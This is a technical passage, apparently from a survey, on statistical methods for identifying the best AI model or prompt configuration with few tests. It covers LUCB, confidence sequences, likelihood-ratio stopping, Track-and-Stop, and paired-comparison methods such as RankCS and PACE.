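| Forty-five more configurations with mean 0.50 | 16,000 | 7,600 | 39,600 | 799,800 |

Halving the gap quadruples the total number of tests. Cutting the allowed error δ to a fifth adds only 16%, because the total depends on δ logarithmically. Each further tenfold cut in δ adds about 6,000 tests. An evaluator already running enough tests to compare close configurations can therefore use a strict error level with relatively few extra tests.

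Weak configurations need few tests under LUCB, whereas equal testing gives them as many as strong ones. Adding five more configurations like E raises LUCB's total by about 2,500 tests, but only 625 of these go to the new configurations. The rest are needed because raising K to 10 lowers each configuration's error level from 0.01 to 0.005, which widens every interval. LUCB++ avoids some of these extra tests by treating upper and lower bounds differently.

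*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) measured similar effects with a betting method that compares models on the same questions. The task was to find the best three of ten simulated models, so the relevant gap lay between third and fourth place. As this gap fell from 0.12 to 0.015, the average number of tests rose 37-fold, from 716 to 26,156. Scaling with 1/gap² would predict a 64-fold increase. The increase was smaller because, when the gap is wide, many models besides the third and fourth still take up tests. The number of questions, which does not depend on how many models answer each one, rose about 74-fold, slightly more than predicted.

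The same experiments confirm that weak models add few tests if the method can skip them. With 60 models and a gap of 0.05, the selective version used 7,065 tests on average. Giving every question to every model took 935 questions, or 56,100 tests.

Some gaps on real leaderboards can be resolved with a manageable number of tests, and others can't. *TraceDance* (2026) presents an automated system that builds benchmarks from records of AI agents at work. Across 107 benchmarks, the overall pass rate was 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference close to the gap between A and B. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in third and fourth place, had pass rates of 28.6% and 28.5%. If their true means differ by 0.001, the stitched bound at α = 0.01 would need about 22 million tests of each to separate them.

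Kuang and Xia found such a gap among the twenty highest-scoring models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions. The fifth and sixth models differed by six questions, a gap of 0.0006. Finding the top five took an average of 2.14 million random draws with replacement, or about 200 per question. Giving every model each question once would have given the exact ranking on the benchmark.

### Why an exact tie has no safe answer

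Two configurations can tie exactly for the best mean, for example if a provider serves the same model under two names. H is then infinite. Kuang and Xia prove that any procedure with a fixed error guarantee can fail to stop on such a tie, whether or not it uses LUCB or confidence sequences. If a procedure names a wrong configuration with probability at most δ < 1/2 whenever there is a single best one, then it stops with probability at most 2δ when two configurations tie for the best (Kuang and Xia write α for δ). With δ = 0.05, a run on a tie has at least a 90% chance of never ending.

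The proof compares the tie with two slightly altered problems. Let A and B tie for first place, and choose a small probability q.

1. Replace each question, independently with probability q, by a rigged question that A gets right and all others get wrong. A is now the only best configuration, so the procedure names anything else with probability at most δ.
2. Run the procedure on the original and the altered problem with the same questions and the same random choices. The runs are identical until a rigged question appears. The probability that one appears among the first n questions is at most nq.
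3. On the original tie, the probability of stopping within n questions and naming something other than A is therefore at most δ + nq. The left side does not depend on q, and q can be as small as one likes, so the limit is δ.
4. Rigging questions in favour of B shows in the same way that the probability of stopping within n questions and naming something other than B is at most δ.
5. Every possible answer differs from A or from B. The probability of stopping within n questions is therefore at most 2δ. This holds for every n, so it also limits the probability of ever stopping.

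If the top two configurations are tied, LUCB with ε = 0 stops with probability at most δ, because it can stop only if a confidence interval doesn't contain the true mean.

An evaluator whose run is still going after 100,000 tests cannot know whether the gap is tiny or zero. Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, conclude that identifying the single best configuration is "not really well-posed" and recommend a tolerance. The evaluator can also return a set of configurations or answer "cannot tell". These three options support different claims.

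### Accepting a configuration within ε of the best

With a tolerance ε, the radii of the top two configurations only have to sum to no more than the gap plus ε. In the running example, ε = 0.02 raises this limit from 0.04 to 0.06. A and B then need about 5,700 tests each, and the total falls from 26,700 to about 12,000. If A and B were tied, they would need about 53,000 tests each, the same as for a true gap of 0.02 with no tolerance.

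The published LUCB1 bound does not reflect the saving in the running example. With a tolerance ε, its H replaces every gap smaller than ε/2 with ε/2. At ε = 0.02, no gap in the example is smaller than 0.01, so H stays at 1,375.

The saving is larger when the gap is small compared with ε. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.7790 on one benchmark and Gemma-4-E4B-It scores 0.7751. If these were their true means, separating them with the stitched bound would take about 1.4 million tests of each model. A tolerance of 0.01 would reduce this to about 110,000, and one of 0.03 to about 18,000. The paper tests its own method with both values as margins.

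After stopping, the evaluator may claim that the named configuration's mean is within ε of the best, with an error probability of at most δ. This does not establish that the configuration is the best or that the runner-up is worse. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces the idea of accepting a configuration within ε of the best to Robert Bechhofer's "indifference zone" of 1954. The name suggests that ε should be a difference that would not change the decision, for instance one that a lower price would outweigh.

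With confidence sequences, the evaluator can choose ε after seeing the data. If all intervals contain their true means, the leader's mean is below the best mean by at most the challenger's upper bound minus the leader's lower bound. In the example of three LUCB rounds, this difference was 0.118 at the start of round 4. An evaluator who stopped there could claim that A is within 0.118 of the best, with the same 5% error limit.

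### Returning a set

The evaluator can instead report the set of configurations that the data have not ruled out. A configuration stays in the set while its upper bound is at least every other configuration's lower bound. If the intervals hold, the best configuration never leaves the set, so the evaluator can stop at any time and claim that the set contains it. In the running example, successive elimination reduces the set to A and B after about 5,200 tests, less than a fifth of the number needed to narrow it to A alone. If A and B were exactly tied, both would usually stay in the set permanently.

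*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for comparing forecasting models. It extends an earlier method that required a fixed sample size, using e-processes and confidence sequences so that the guarantee holds at every time. The size of the set reflects how much remains uncertain. Membership alone is weak evidence that a model is good, since the set contains every model at the start of a run.

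A stronger claim is that the set contains exactly the configurations within ε of the best. Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, argue that finding this set suits screening, where every good candidate goes on to a more expensive test. Fixing the size of the set beforehand would not work as well, because the number of good candidates can vary widely. In one *New Yorker* caption contest, 27 captions had ratings within 20% of the best, and in another, 748 did.

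Supporting this claim can take more tests than naming the winner, because the evaluator must decide on which side of the cutoff μ₁ − ε each configuration lies. The cutoff is unknown, so the evaluator must also estimate A's mean accurately. At ε = 0.05, the cutoff in the running example is 0.67, only 0.01 below B. The measure that Mason and colleagues use in place of H is then about 20,300, fifteen times the value of H for finding the single best configuration. At ε = 0.08, B and C are each 0.04 from the cutoff, and the measure falls to about 2,050. At ε = 0.04, B lies exactly on the cutoff and the problem of ties returns.

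Mason and colleagues solve this with a slack γ. The set must contain every configuration within ε of the best and none more than ε + γ below it, and it may include or omit those in between. Each configuration then contributes at most 1/γ² to the measure. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.03, the measure drops from 20,300 to about 2,500. The evaluator may claim that the set omits nothing within 0.05 of the best and includes nothing more than 0.08 below it.

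The algorithm combines UCB and LUCB. In each round, it tests the configuration with the highest upper bound to locate the cutoff. It also tests one configuration on each side of the cutoff, chosen from those whose position is still uncertain.

### Answering "cannot tell"

An evaluator using LUCB can give up at any time and report that the top configurations cannot yet be told apart. Giving up never adds a wrong answer, so the error limit still holds, but nothing limits how often the evaluator gives up. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) add such a limit in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*. Their procedures answer "?" with probability at most a and name a wrong configuration with probability at most δ.

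If both limits must hold for every set of means with a single best configuration, abstention hardly helps. Restarting a procedure that meets both limits with new data after each "?" until it names a configuration gives a procedure that never abstains and has an error probability of at most δ/(1 − a). Comparing how many tests the two procedures need shows that abstention can save at most a fraction a of the tests needed at that error level. One optimal procedure decides at random whether to abstain before testing anything, and if it does not abstain, it runs an ordinary method. With a = 0.1, it saves 10% of the tests, so near-ties still need almost as many tests as before.

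Much larger savings are possible if the limits only have to hold on average over a known prior distribution of the means. The procedure can then save its abstentions for near-ties. Suppose the prior probability of a gap below x is about κx when x is small. Without abstention, the procedure can afford to guess only when the gap is below about δ/κ. Every larger gap x costs about 1/x² tests, and averaging this cost over the prior gives

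∫ κ/x² dx ≈ κ²/δ,

where the integral starts at δ/κ. With abstention, the procedure can give up on all gaps below about (a + δ)/κ, so the average falls to about κ²/(a + δ), multiplied by a logarithm for the required confidence. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible cost is of the order

( κ²/(a + δ) )·( 1 + ln((a + δ)/δ) ).

When δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, this expression grows 100-fold without abstention but only about 2.6-fold with a = 0.1. If the error limit had to hold for every set of means, the integral would start at zero and the average number of tests would be infinite.

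The method that achieves this order tests all configurations equally in stages, looking for a smaller gap each time. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it estimates how many more tests a reliable decision would need. If the number is too high, it usually abstains. Otherwise it collects new data to confirm the leader. In simulations with five configurations and 100,000 sets of means drawn from the prior, the observed error and abstention rates stayed within their limits. A higher abstention limit reduced the average number of tests at every error level.

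The evaluator may claim that, if the means follow the prior, at most a fraction δ of many evaluations will name a wrong configuration. This is weaker than δ-correctness, which holds for the particular configurations under test. The theory also assumes normally distributed scores and independent normal priors. If the candidates are slight variants of one prompt, near-ties may be far more common than the prior implies, and both limits can fail. An answer of "?" means only that the procedure stopped without separating the top configurations, which may still differ in quality.

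## The lower bound on cost and likelihood-ratio stopping

In the running example, LUCB with the stitched bound needs about 26,700 tests if the sample means equal the true means. Some of these tests are unavoidable, because a procedure that errs in at most 5% of runs must collect enough data to tell the true problem from similar problems with a different winner. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) turns this requirement into a lower bound on the expected number of tests. For the running example, the bound is about 2,900, roughly a ninth of LUCB's total.

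### Evidence against every alternative

In a second problem, A's mean score is 0.699, B's is 0.701, and the others are unchanged, so B is the best. A δ-correct procedure names A with probability at least 1 − δ in the true problem and at most δ in the second. It can distinguish the two problems only by their scores, so it must collect enough scores to meet both bounds.

L is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the true means in the numerator and the alternative means in the denominator, and it measures the evidence for the true means over the alternative. If configuration i has true mean μᵢ and alternative mean λᵢ, each test of it adds kl(μᵢ, λᵢ) to L on average. If Nᵢ is the number of tests of configuration i when the run stops, the expected value of L at that point is the sum of E[Nᵢ]·kl(μᵢ, λᵢ) over all configurations.

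Kaufmann and colleagues proved how large this sum must be. Let p be the probability of naming A in the true problem and p′ the same probability in the alternative. A run's probability in the alternative is its probability in the true problem multiplied by exp(−L). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

p′ ≥ p·exp(−E[L | the run names A]).

Rearranging shows that the average evidence in runs that name A is at least ln(p/p′). In the other runs it is at least ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), by the same argument. Weighting these two amounts by p and 1 − p gives kl(p, p′). Since p ≥ 1 − δ and p′ ≤ δ,

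Σ E[Nᵢ]·kl(μᵢ, λᵢ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ).

This is the change-of-measure argument. The right-hand side is 2.65 at δ = 0.05 and approaches ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

### T* and the optimal shares

The inequality holds for every alternative with a different winner. Which alternative is hardest to exclude depends on how the evaluator divides the tests. If wᵢ is the share that goes to configuration i, define T* by

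1/T* = max over w of ( min over λ of Σ wᵢ·kl(μᵢ, λᵢ) ).

The minimum selects the alternative that is hardest to exclude with the given shares, and the maximum selects the shares that make even this alternative as easy to exclude as possible. The bound of Garivier and Kaufmann is then

E[τ] ≥ T*·kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where τ is the total number of tests. It limits the average, so a single run may be shorter.

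For two configurations with normally distributed scores of variance σ², the divergence between means a and b is (a − b)²/(2σ²). The closest alternative moves both means to their weighted average, with B a hair above A. The evidence per test against it is w₁w₂·gap²/(2σ²), which is largest when both shares are one half. Hence

T* = 8σ²/gap².

The variance of A's scores is 0.202 and that of B's is 0.218, so 0.21 is a reasonable value for both. With a gap of 0.04, T* = 8 × 0.21/0.0016 = 1,050, and the bound is 1,050 × 2.65, or about 2,800 tests in total across A and B. The exact divergences for right-or-wrong scores also give a T* of about 1,050.

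Many of these tests are needed only because the means are unknown. If the evaluator knew that the two means were 0.72 and 0.68 but not which was which, the only alternative to rule out would be the one with the means swapped. Wald's sequential test would then need about 2σ²/gap²·ln(1/δ) tests, a quarter of the number needed when the means are unknown.

With all five configurations and the same variance, T* rises to about 1,105 and the bound to about 2,900. The optimal shares are 47.6% for A, 47.5% for B, 2.8% for C, 1.4% for D and 0.8% for E. T* has no simple formula for more than two configurations, but with normal scores it lies between 2σ²H and 4σ²H, so the complexity measure H determines T* to within a factor of two for a given variance.

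### Stopping on a likelihood ratio

The same reasoning leads to a stopping rule. For the leader and one rival, the evaluator finds the pair of means that fits the scores best among all pairs in which the rival is at least as good. The generalized likelihood ratio statistic Z is the log-likelihood of the scores under the two sample means minus their log-likelihood under this pair. For normal scores,

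Z = (difference in sample means)² / ( 2σ²·(1/N + 1/N′) ),

where N and N′ are the numbers of tests of the leader and the rival. The evaluator stops when Z exceeds a threshold β for every rival. To allow a tolerance, *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) adds ε to the difference in sample means. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) applies the same rule to a different problem by changing the set of alternatives.

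Suppose the rule returns a wrong configuration i. Configuration 1 is truly better than i, so the true means of the two are among the pairs of values that the rule had to exclude, and the evidence against them must have exceeded β. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, bound the probability that this ever happens for one pair of configurations and sum the bound over the K − 1 pairs that include configuration 1. As with LUCB, the proof works for any way of choosing the tests.

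The likelihood-ratio rule stops earlier than the separation rule at the same threshold. Suppose two configurations have had n tests each and their sample means differ by d. Then Z = n·d²/(4σ²), and the likelihood-ratio rule stops at

n = 4σ²β/d².

For the separation rule, each interval contains the means m with n(X̄ₙ − m)²/(2σ²) ≤ β, so its radius is σ·√(2β/n). The intervals separate when d exceeds two radii, which happens at

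n = 8σ²β/d².

The separation rule thus needs exactly twice as many tests as the likelihood-ratio rule. When the intervals separate, the midpoint between the sample means lies outside both, so the leader's scores and the rival's scores each supply β units of evidence against it. The likelihood-ratio rule adds the two amounts and stops when the sum reaches β. The separation rule in effect protects against both sample means being as wrong as their intervals allow, at once and in opposite directions, which is much rarer than one of them being that wrong.

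An evaluator who wants to publish an interval for every mean score still needs confidence sequences. Kaufmann and Koolen point out that the threshold for K − 1 pairs bounds the probability of choosing the wrong winner but does not give a valid joint confidence region for all the means.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann combined this stopping rule with a sampling rule that aims for the optimal shares. Their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, works as follows.

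1. Test every configuration once.
2. Compute the optimal shares as if the sample means were the true means.
3. If any configuration has had fewer than √t − K/2 of the t tests so far, test the one with the fewest. Otherwise, test the one that is furthest behind its share.
4. Compute Z for the leader against every rival. If the smallest Z exceeds the threshold, stop and return the leader. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

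The forced tests in step 3 correct for unlucky starts. They are rarely useful, but without them a run may never end when the second- and third-best configurations are tied. As δ shrinks to zero, the expected number of tests divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, and no δ-correct procedure can do better in this limit.

For right-or-wrong scores, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the threshold ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) makes the stopping rule δ-correct. With this threshold, Track-and-Stop would need about 16,300 tests in the running example if the sample means equalled the true means, not far below the 18,100 for LUCB with the normal mixture. Track-and-Stop would save less than half the tests that LUCB needs with the stitched bound, because the proved threshold, 14.8 at the end of the run, is higher than the 10.4 implicit in the stitched bound.

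Kaufmann and Koolen's threshold grows only like ln ln t, so it is eventually lower. But with five configurations and δ = 0.05, it is about 36 at this sample size and becomes the lower of the two only at around 10¹⁷ tests.

Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations used δ = 0.1 and right-or-wrong scores. The table gives the average number of tests over 3,000 runs, and the column headings list the true accuracies.

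| Procedure | 0.50, 0.45, 0.43, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Racing with likelihood ratios | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| Racing with Kullback–Leibler intervals | 9,590 | 3,334 |

Track-and-Stop needed about half as many tests as KL-LUCB in both problems. In racing, replacing separate intervals with likelihood ratios was enough to save 53% in the first problem but saved only 8% in the second. Racing tests the last two survivors equally often, while the optimal shares in the second problem are 34% for the best configuration and 25% for the runner-up. This puts racing at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why likelihood ratios helped so little.

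The lower bound for the first problem is about 1,700 samples, so even Track-and-Stop used 2.3 times the minimum. Its total is consistent with a stopping threshold of about ln((ln t + 1)/δ). That threshold worked in the simulations, but no theorem in the paper covers it. The proved threshold would have raised the total to more than 13,000.

### From 2,800 tests to 26,700

The number of tests of A and B is proportional to both the variance and the threshold, so the difference between the lower bound and LUCB splits into separate factors. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those in the rows above.

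| Requirement | Threshold | Tests of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.65 | 2,780 |
| ln(1/δ) instead of kl(δ, 1 − δ) | 3.00 | 3,150 |
| Two-sided intervals with δ/5 each | 5.30 | 5,560 |
| Validity at every sample size | 10.37 | 10,890 |
| Variance of 0.25 instead of 0.21 | 10.37 | 12,960 |
| Two separate intervals instead of one test | 10.37 | 25,920 |

C, D and E account for the rest of the 26,700. The two largest factors, each close to two, are the separate intervals and the time-uniform threshold. A normal mixture tuned for 1,000 questions lowers the threshold from 10.4 to 7.0. With a gap of 0.01, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the looser threshold ln(t/δ) made runs about three times as long as ln((ln t + 1)/δ) did, at comparable error rates. The threshold for a single planned look, ln(1/δ), was so low that the error rate could exceed δ.

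Unused variance information costs only 19% here, but it would be the largest factor for two configurations near 95% accuracy.

LUCB's sampling shares add almost no tests in this example, since the leader's 50% is close to the optimal 47.6%. If nine configurations tied for second place, the leader's optimal share would be 25%, and giving it half of the tests would raise the total by 25% under the likelihood-ratio rule. The shares should also reflect differences in variance. With two configurations, the optimal numbers of tests are proportional to the standard deviations of their scores, and testing both equally can require up to twice as many tests in total.

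### LUCB as δ tends to zero

Kejriwal, Karamchandani and Nair (2025), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Confidence Interval Based Algorithms*, analysed LUCB in the same limit as Track-and-Stop. Their version occasionally forces a test of a neglected configuration. When δ is very small, the sample means settle long before the run ends. The rivals' upper bounds then fall together until they meet the leader's lower bound at a distance M below the best mean. Because LUCB gives the leader half of all tests, M satisfies

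1/M² = Σ 1/(Δᵢ − M)²,

where the sum runs over the rivals and Δᵢ is the distance of rival i from the best. For scores with variance 1, the number of tests is at most about (4/M²)·ln(1/δ).

They also propose LUCB Greedy, which tests only one of the leader and the challenger, whichever has had fewer tests. The leader therefore receives about as many tests as the runner-up, and the bounds meet halfway between their means. The limit becomes

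( 16/Δ₂² + Σ 2/(Δᵢ − Δ₂/2)² )·ln(1/δ),

where the sum starts at the third-best configuration.

For normal scores, Kejriwal and colleagues prove that the expected number of tests is at most 6 times the lower bound with LUCB and 4 times with LUCB Greedy. Both figures are multiplied by a tuning constant above 1, which was 1.2 in their simulations. The factor of 6 is probably too high, since in their numerical work LUCB stayed within 4 times the bound, multiplied by the same constant. With only two configurations, both formulas give exactly 2T*, the number of tests needed when using separate intervals.

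Which algorithm needs fewer tests depends on the problem. In one simulation, the best of ten configurations had a mean of 2 and the other nine had means of 1.2, with variance 1. The formulas give 100·ln(1/δ) tests for LUCB and 125·ln(1/δ) for LUCB Greedy, while T* is 50. LUCB needs fewer because it tests the leader more, and a narrow interval for the leader helps rule out all nine rivals at once. In another simulation, where the weaker rivals were spread out and easier to rule out, LUCB Greedy was faster. In the running example, with a variance of 0.25, both formulas give about 2,590·ln(1/δ).

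At δ = 0.05, that amounts to about 7,800 tests, compared with 26,700 for the stitched bound. The formula includes only the ln(1/δ) part of the threshold, which is 3.0 out of 10.4. The other terms become negligible only at extremely small δ. Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the stitched threshold would be 36% higher than ln(1/δ).

### Why small-δ limits can mislead at δ = 0.05

Simchowitz and colleagues identify two further reasons a run needs extra tests, both of which become negligible in the limit. One is that the evaluator must learn the optimal shares, which T* assumes are known from the start. When δ is tiny, this learning phase is a small part of a very long run, but at δ = 0.05 it can be most of the run.

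They show this with a problem in which the evaluator knows the list of mean scores but not which configuration has which. Suppose one configuration is best and all the others are a distance Δ below it. To confirm the winner, the evaluator could test it alone until its mean was clearly the highest on the list, which takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² tests however many rivals there are. But the evaluator must first find the winner, and averaged over all ways of assigning the means, any δ-correct procedure with δ ≤ 1/8 needs on the order of K/Δ² tests. Ignoring constants, the limit is accurate for 100 configurations only when δ is as small as about 10⁻⁴³.

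In *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) add a term for this cost to the lower bound for a related problem, deciding whether the lowest mean is below a given level. The original bound suggests testing only the lowest configuration, but they prove that any procedure that treats the configurations alike must test all of them. Their extra term is positive only if δ is below 1/(2K³). For five configurations this threshold is 0.004, so the term does not improve the bound at δ = 0.05.

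Having many rivals at once also requires extra tests. The change-of-measure argument compares the true problem with one alternative at a time, so it leaves out the effect of the few weak configurations that score well by luck. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when all the rivals are equally weak, some configurations, including the best, need on the order of ln(K)/Δ² tests each. An evaluator who fixes each configuration's share of the tests beforehand must give every weak configuration the extra tests, which makes the total too high by a factor of order ln K.

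In their simulation of LUCB and the oracle, the penalty for fixed shares stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 times LUCB's number of samples at every size from 10 to 100,000 configurations, rather than growing in this way.

The lower bound remains valid at δ = 0.05, but no procedure is likely to come close to it with hundreds of prompts. When two of five configurations receive nearly all the tests, there is little to learn about what share each should get, and the choice of threshold and stopping rule matters more.

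## Comparing configurations on the same questions

The lower bound of about 2,800 tests for A and B assumes a separately drawn question for every test. An evaluator can use fewer tests by giving both configurations the same questions and comparing their scores on each one. Some questions are easy for most models and others are hard, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared variation.

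### What a shared question adds

Suppose A and B disagree on 10% of questions. Their accuracies are 0.72 and 0.68, so A alone must be right on 7% of questions and B alone on 3%. The score difference D is therefore 1 with probability 0.07, −1 with probability 0.03 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the gap, 0.04, and its variance is

0.10 − 0.04² = 0.098.

With separately drawn questions, the variance of the difference between the two scores is 0.202 + 0.218 = 0.42. The number of questions needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so about 23% as many questions are enough when both configurations answer the same ones.

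LUCB computes a separate interval for each configuration, so its stopping rule doesn't benefit from testing configurations A and B on the same questions. When they share questions, a run of hard ones lowers both sample means by about the same amount and hardly changes the difference between them. A's sample mean is therefore unlikely to be too high while B's is too low, but LUCB's requirement that the intervals separate still allows for that case.

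Replacing the two intervals with one interval for the mean difference helps only if that interval adapts to the variance. At α = 0.01, the stitched bound for scores between −1 and 1 would need about 13,200 shared questions for a radius below 0.04, slightly more than the 12,960 for two separate intervals.

Betting adapts automatically. A gambler who stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on A outscoring B multiplies that wealth by 1 + λD. With λ = 0.4, the best fixed fraction here, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 when only A is right, shrinks to 0.6 of its size when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. Its logarithm grows on average by

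0.07·ln 1.4 + 0.03·ln 0.6 = 0.0082

per question, so it takes about 360 questions to turn 1 into 20. If A and B answered independently, the best fraction would be 0.095 and the same growth would take about 1,570 questions. A real run takes longer because the evaluator has to learn a good fraction from the data.

The saving depends on how often A and B disagree. With a gap of 0.04, they disagree on at least 4% of questions, and on exactly 4% if A gets every question right that B does. They disagree on at most 60%, which happens if they never get the same question wrong. The variance is then 0.60, which is higher than with separate questions. Similar models are unlikely to disagree this much.

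### Eliminating configurations by their differences

Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, apply paired differences to successive elimination. In each round, all remaining configurations answer the same question. The procedure discards configuration i once an empirical-Bernstein lower bound on μⱼ − μᵢ rises above zero for some other configuration j. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of questions needed to discard i is

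Var(Xⱼ − Xᵢ)/(μⱼ − μᵢ)² + 1/(μⱼ − μᵢ).

For A and B this is 62 + 25 = 87, compared with 262 + 25 = 287 if they answer independently. The second term limits the benefit of correlation. For right-or-wrong scores, a gap of 0.04 requires disagreement on at least 4% of questions, and the evaluator must wait for such questions to come up.

The formula uses whichever better configuration j gives the smallest value, which need not be the best configuration. Suppose B is a revised version of a prompt G, and the revision fixes 4% of questions and breaks none, so G's accuracy is 0.64. If A answers independently of both, the formula gives 24 + 25 = 49 for comparing G with B and 68 + 12 = 80 for comparing G with A, even though A's lead over G is twice B's. B can therefore help to discard G even if the evaluator already knows that B is not the best.

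For this reason, the algorithm continues to test a configuration after discarding it. The proof requires testing a configuration discarded in round t up to round 82t. In the simulations, even a much shorter extension needed more tests than stopping at once. These simulations used normally distributed scores, with ten configurations at correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sixteen configurations in highly correlated clusters. The number of tests fell as the correlation rose, including when only the weaker configurations were correlated.

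The published constants can cancel the gain from shared questions at ordinary sample sizes. With K = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10% disagreement, the test would need about 17,100 shared questions to separate A from B. It would need 45,300 if the answers were independent, but separate stitched intervals need only 12,960. The test uses a union bound over all sample sizes and all pairs, and betting avoids the union bound over sample sizes.

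### Ranks from pairwise wealth

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, bet on paired differences to produce a set of possible ranks for every configuration. Their method, RankCS, keeps a separate wealth for each statement of the form "A is better than B". This wealth is the average wealth of five gamblers, each of whom stakes a fixed fraction between 0.03 and 0.5. If A is not better than B, the average reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

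RankCS then considers every possible ordering of the configurations, including ties. For example, if the correct ordering from best to worst is B, A, C, the wealth values for "A is better than B", "C is better than A" and "C is better than B" should all stay small. RankCS eliminates this ordering when the average of the three reaches 1/α. An average of e-processes on the same questions is also an e-process, however strongly they depend on one another, so the true ordering has probability at most α of ever being eliminated. If it is never eliminated, any statement that holds in every remaining ordering is correct.

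Averaging can dilute the evidence. If only the wealth for "A is better than B" grows in this example, it has to reach about 60 to raise the average to 20. An ordering of fifteen configurations without ties involves 105 such statements, so if the wealth for only one of them grows, it has to reach about 2,100.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results. Fixed-sample rank intervals, which are designed for a single look, produced at least one false statement in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test used, compared with 1.6% for RankCS. The fixed-sample intervals already corrected for comparing many pairs and produced false statements in less than 4% of runs at a single planned look, so the increase came from the repeated looks.

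They also applied RankCS to the recorded answers of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that covers six benchmarks. For the twenty highest-scoring models on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, RankCS had established half of the true pairwise differences in benchmark average halfway through the questions and 99% by the end. On the smaller ARC-Challenge, it had established none halfway through and 82% by the end.

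An evaluator can stop testing a model once it is clear, for example, whether the model is in the top three. Determining this for all 395 models took 6.2% of the tests in a full MMLU evaluation, because most models were far from third place. For the top twenty models alone, it took 31%. Testing of a model cannot resume after it stops, and until then the model has to answer every question.

### One account for each possible answer

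PACE, Kuang and Xia's method, tests each possible answer directly. To find the best m of K configurations, it treats every set of m configurations as a candidate answer. A candidate is correct if every configuration in the set has a mean at least as high as that of every configuration outside it. Each candidate has its own wealth account, which starts at 1. PACE processes each new question as follows.

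1. From earlier scores, compute the sample means. For each candidate, find the closest set of means that would make it correct.
2. Use the changes needed to reach those means as weights. Outsiders whose means must come down get positive weights, and members whose means must go up get negative ones. Rescale the weights so that each side adds up to one.
3. Score the new question. The payoff z is the weighted average of the outsiders' scores minus the weighted average of the members' scores.
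4. Multiply the candidate's wealth by 1 + λz, where λ is between 0 and ½ and depends only on earlier payoffs.
5. Reject the candidate if its wealth has reached 1/α. Stop when only one candidate remains.

Kuang and Xia illustrate the weights with the task of finding the best two of three models, here called P, Q and R, whose sample means are 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. The candidate {P, R} is correct only if R is at least as good as Q, and the closest means that satisfy this are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50. Only the means of Q and R change, so the payoff is Q's score minus R's. If Q outscores R on the next question, the wealth against {P, R} grows.

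The candidate {Q, R} conflicts with the data much more. For it to be correct, all three means would have to move to 0.60, which lowers P's by 0.20, raises Q's by 0.09 and raises R's by 0.11. The payoff is P's score minus 0.45 times Q's score minus 0.55 times R's score. The candidate {P, Q} already agrees with the sample means, so PACE places no bet against it.

Each payoff is the difference between two averages, so anything that shifts all scores on a question equally cancels out. If the candidate is correct, the expected payoff is zero or negative for any weights chosen from past data. The wealth is then a test supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

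The fraction λ is the one that would have produced the most wealth on past payoffs, after a penalty for large bets:

λ = the b from 0 to ½ that maximizes Σ ln(1 + b·z) + ½·ln(1 − b²).

The sum runs over earlier questions, and the first bet is zero. The penalty matters mainly at the beginning, when a few lucky payoffs could otherwise make the bet too large.

PACE needs no correction for the number of candidates. It gives a wrong answer only if it rejects the correct candidate, so only that candidate's account can cause an error. The evaluator can therefore set α to the whole error level δ and, when δ = 0.05, reject a candidate once its account reaches 20, regardless of the number of configurations. LUCB, in contrast, has to divide δ among the K configurations. Testing all 20 ordered pairs of five configurations with a union bound would raise the threshold from 20 to 400 and double its logarithm.

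### Asking only the configurations in doubt

In its basic form, PACE tests every configuration on every question. The selective version compares the current top-m set with each surviving candidate set and tests only configurations that are in one set but not the other. In the running example with m = 1, if A leads and the surviving candidates are A, B and C, PACE tests these three on the next question and skips D and E. Once only A and B survive, each question requires two tests.

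PACE sends question t to every configuration with probability 1/√t. About 200 of the first 10,000 questions therefore go to all configurations, which is enough to correct the estimate of one that started badly. A skipped configuration also returns if the leader changes and the skipped configuration's position matters again. PACE chooses which configurations will answer before it receives the question, so the payoffs remain fair bets and the error limit still holds.

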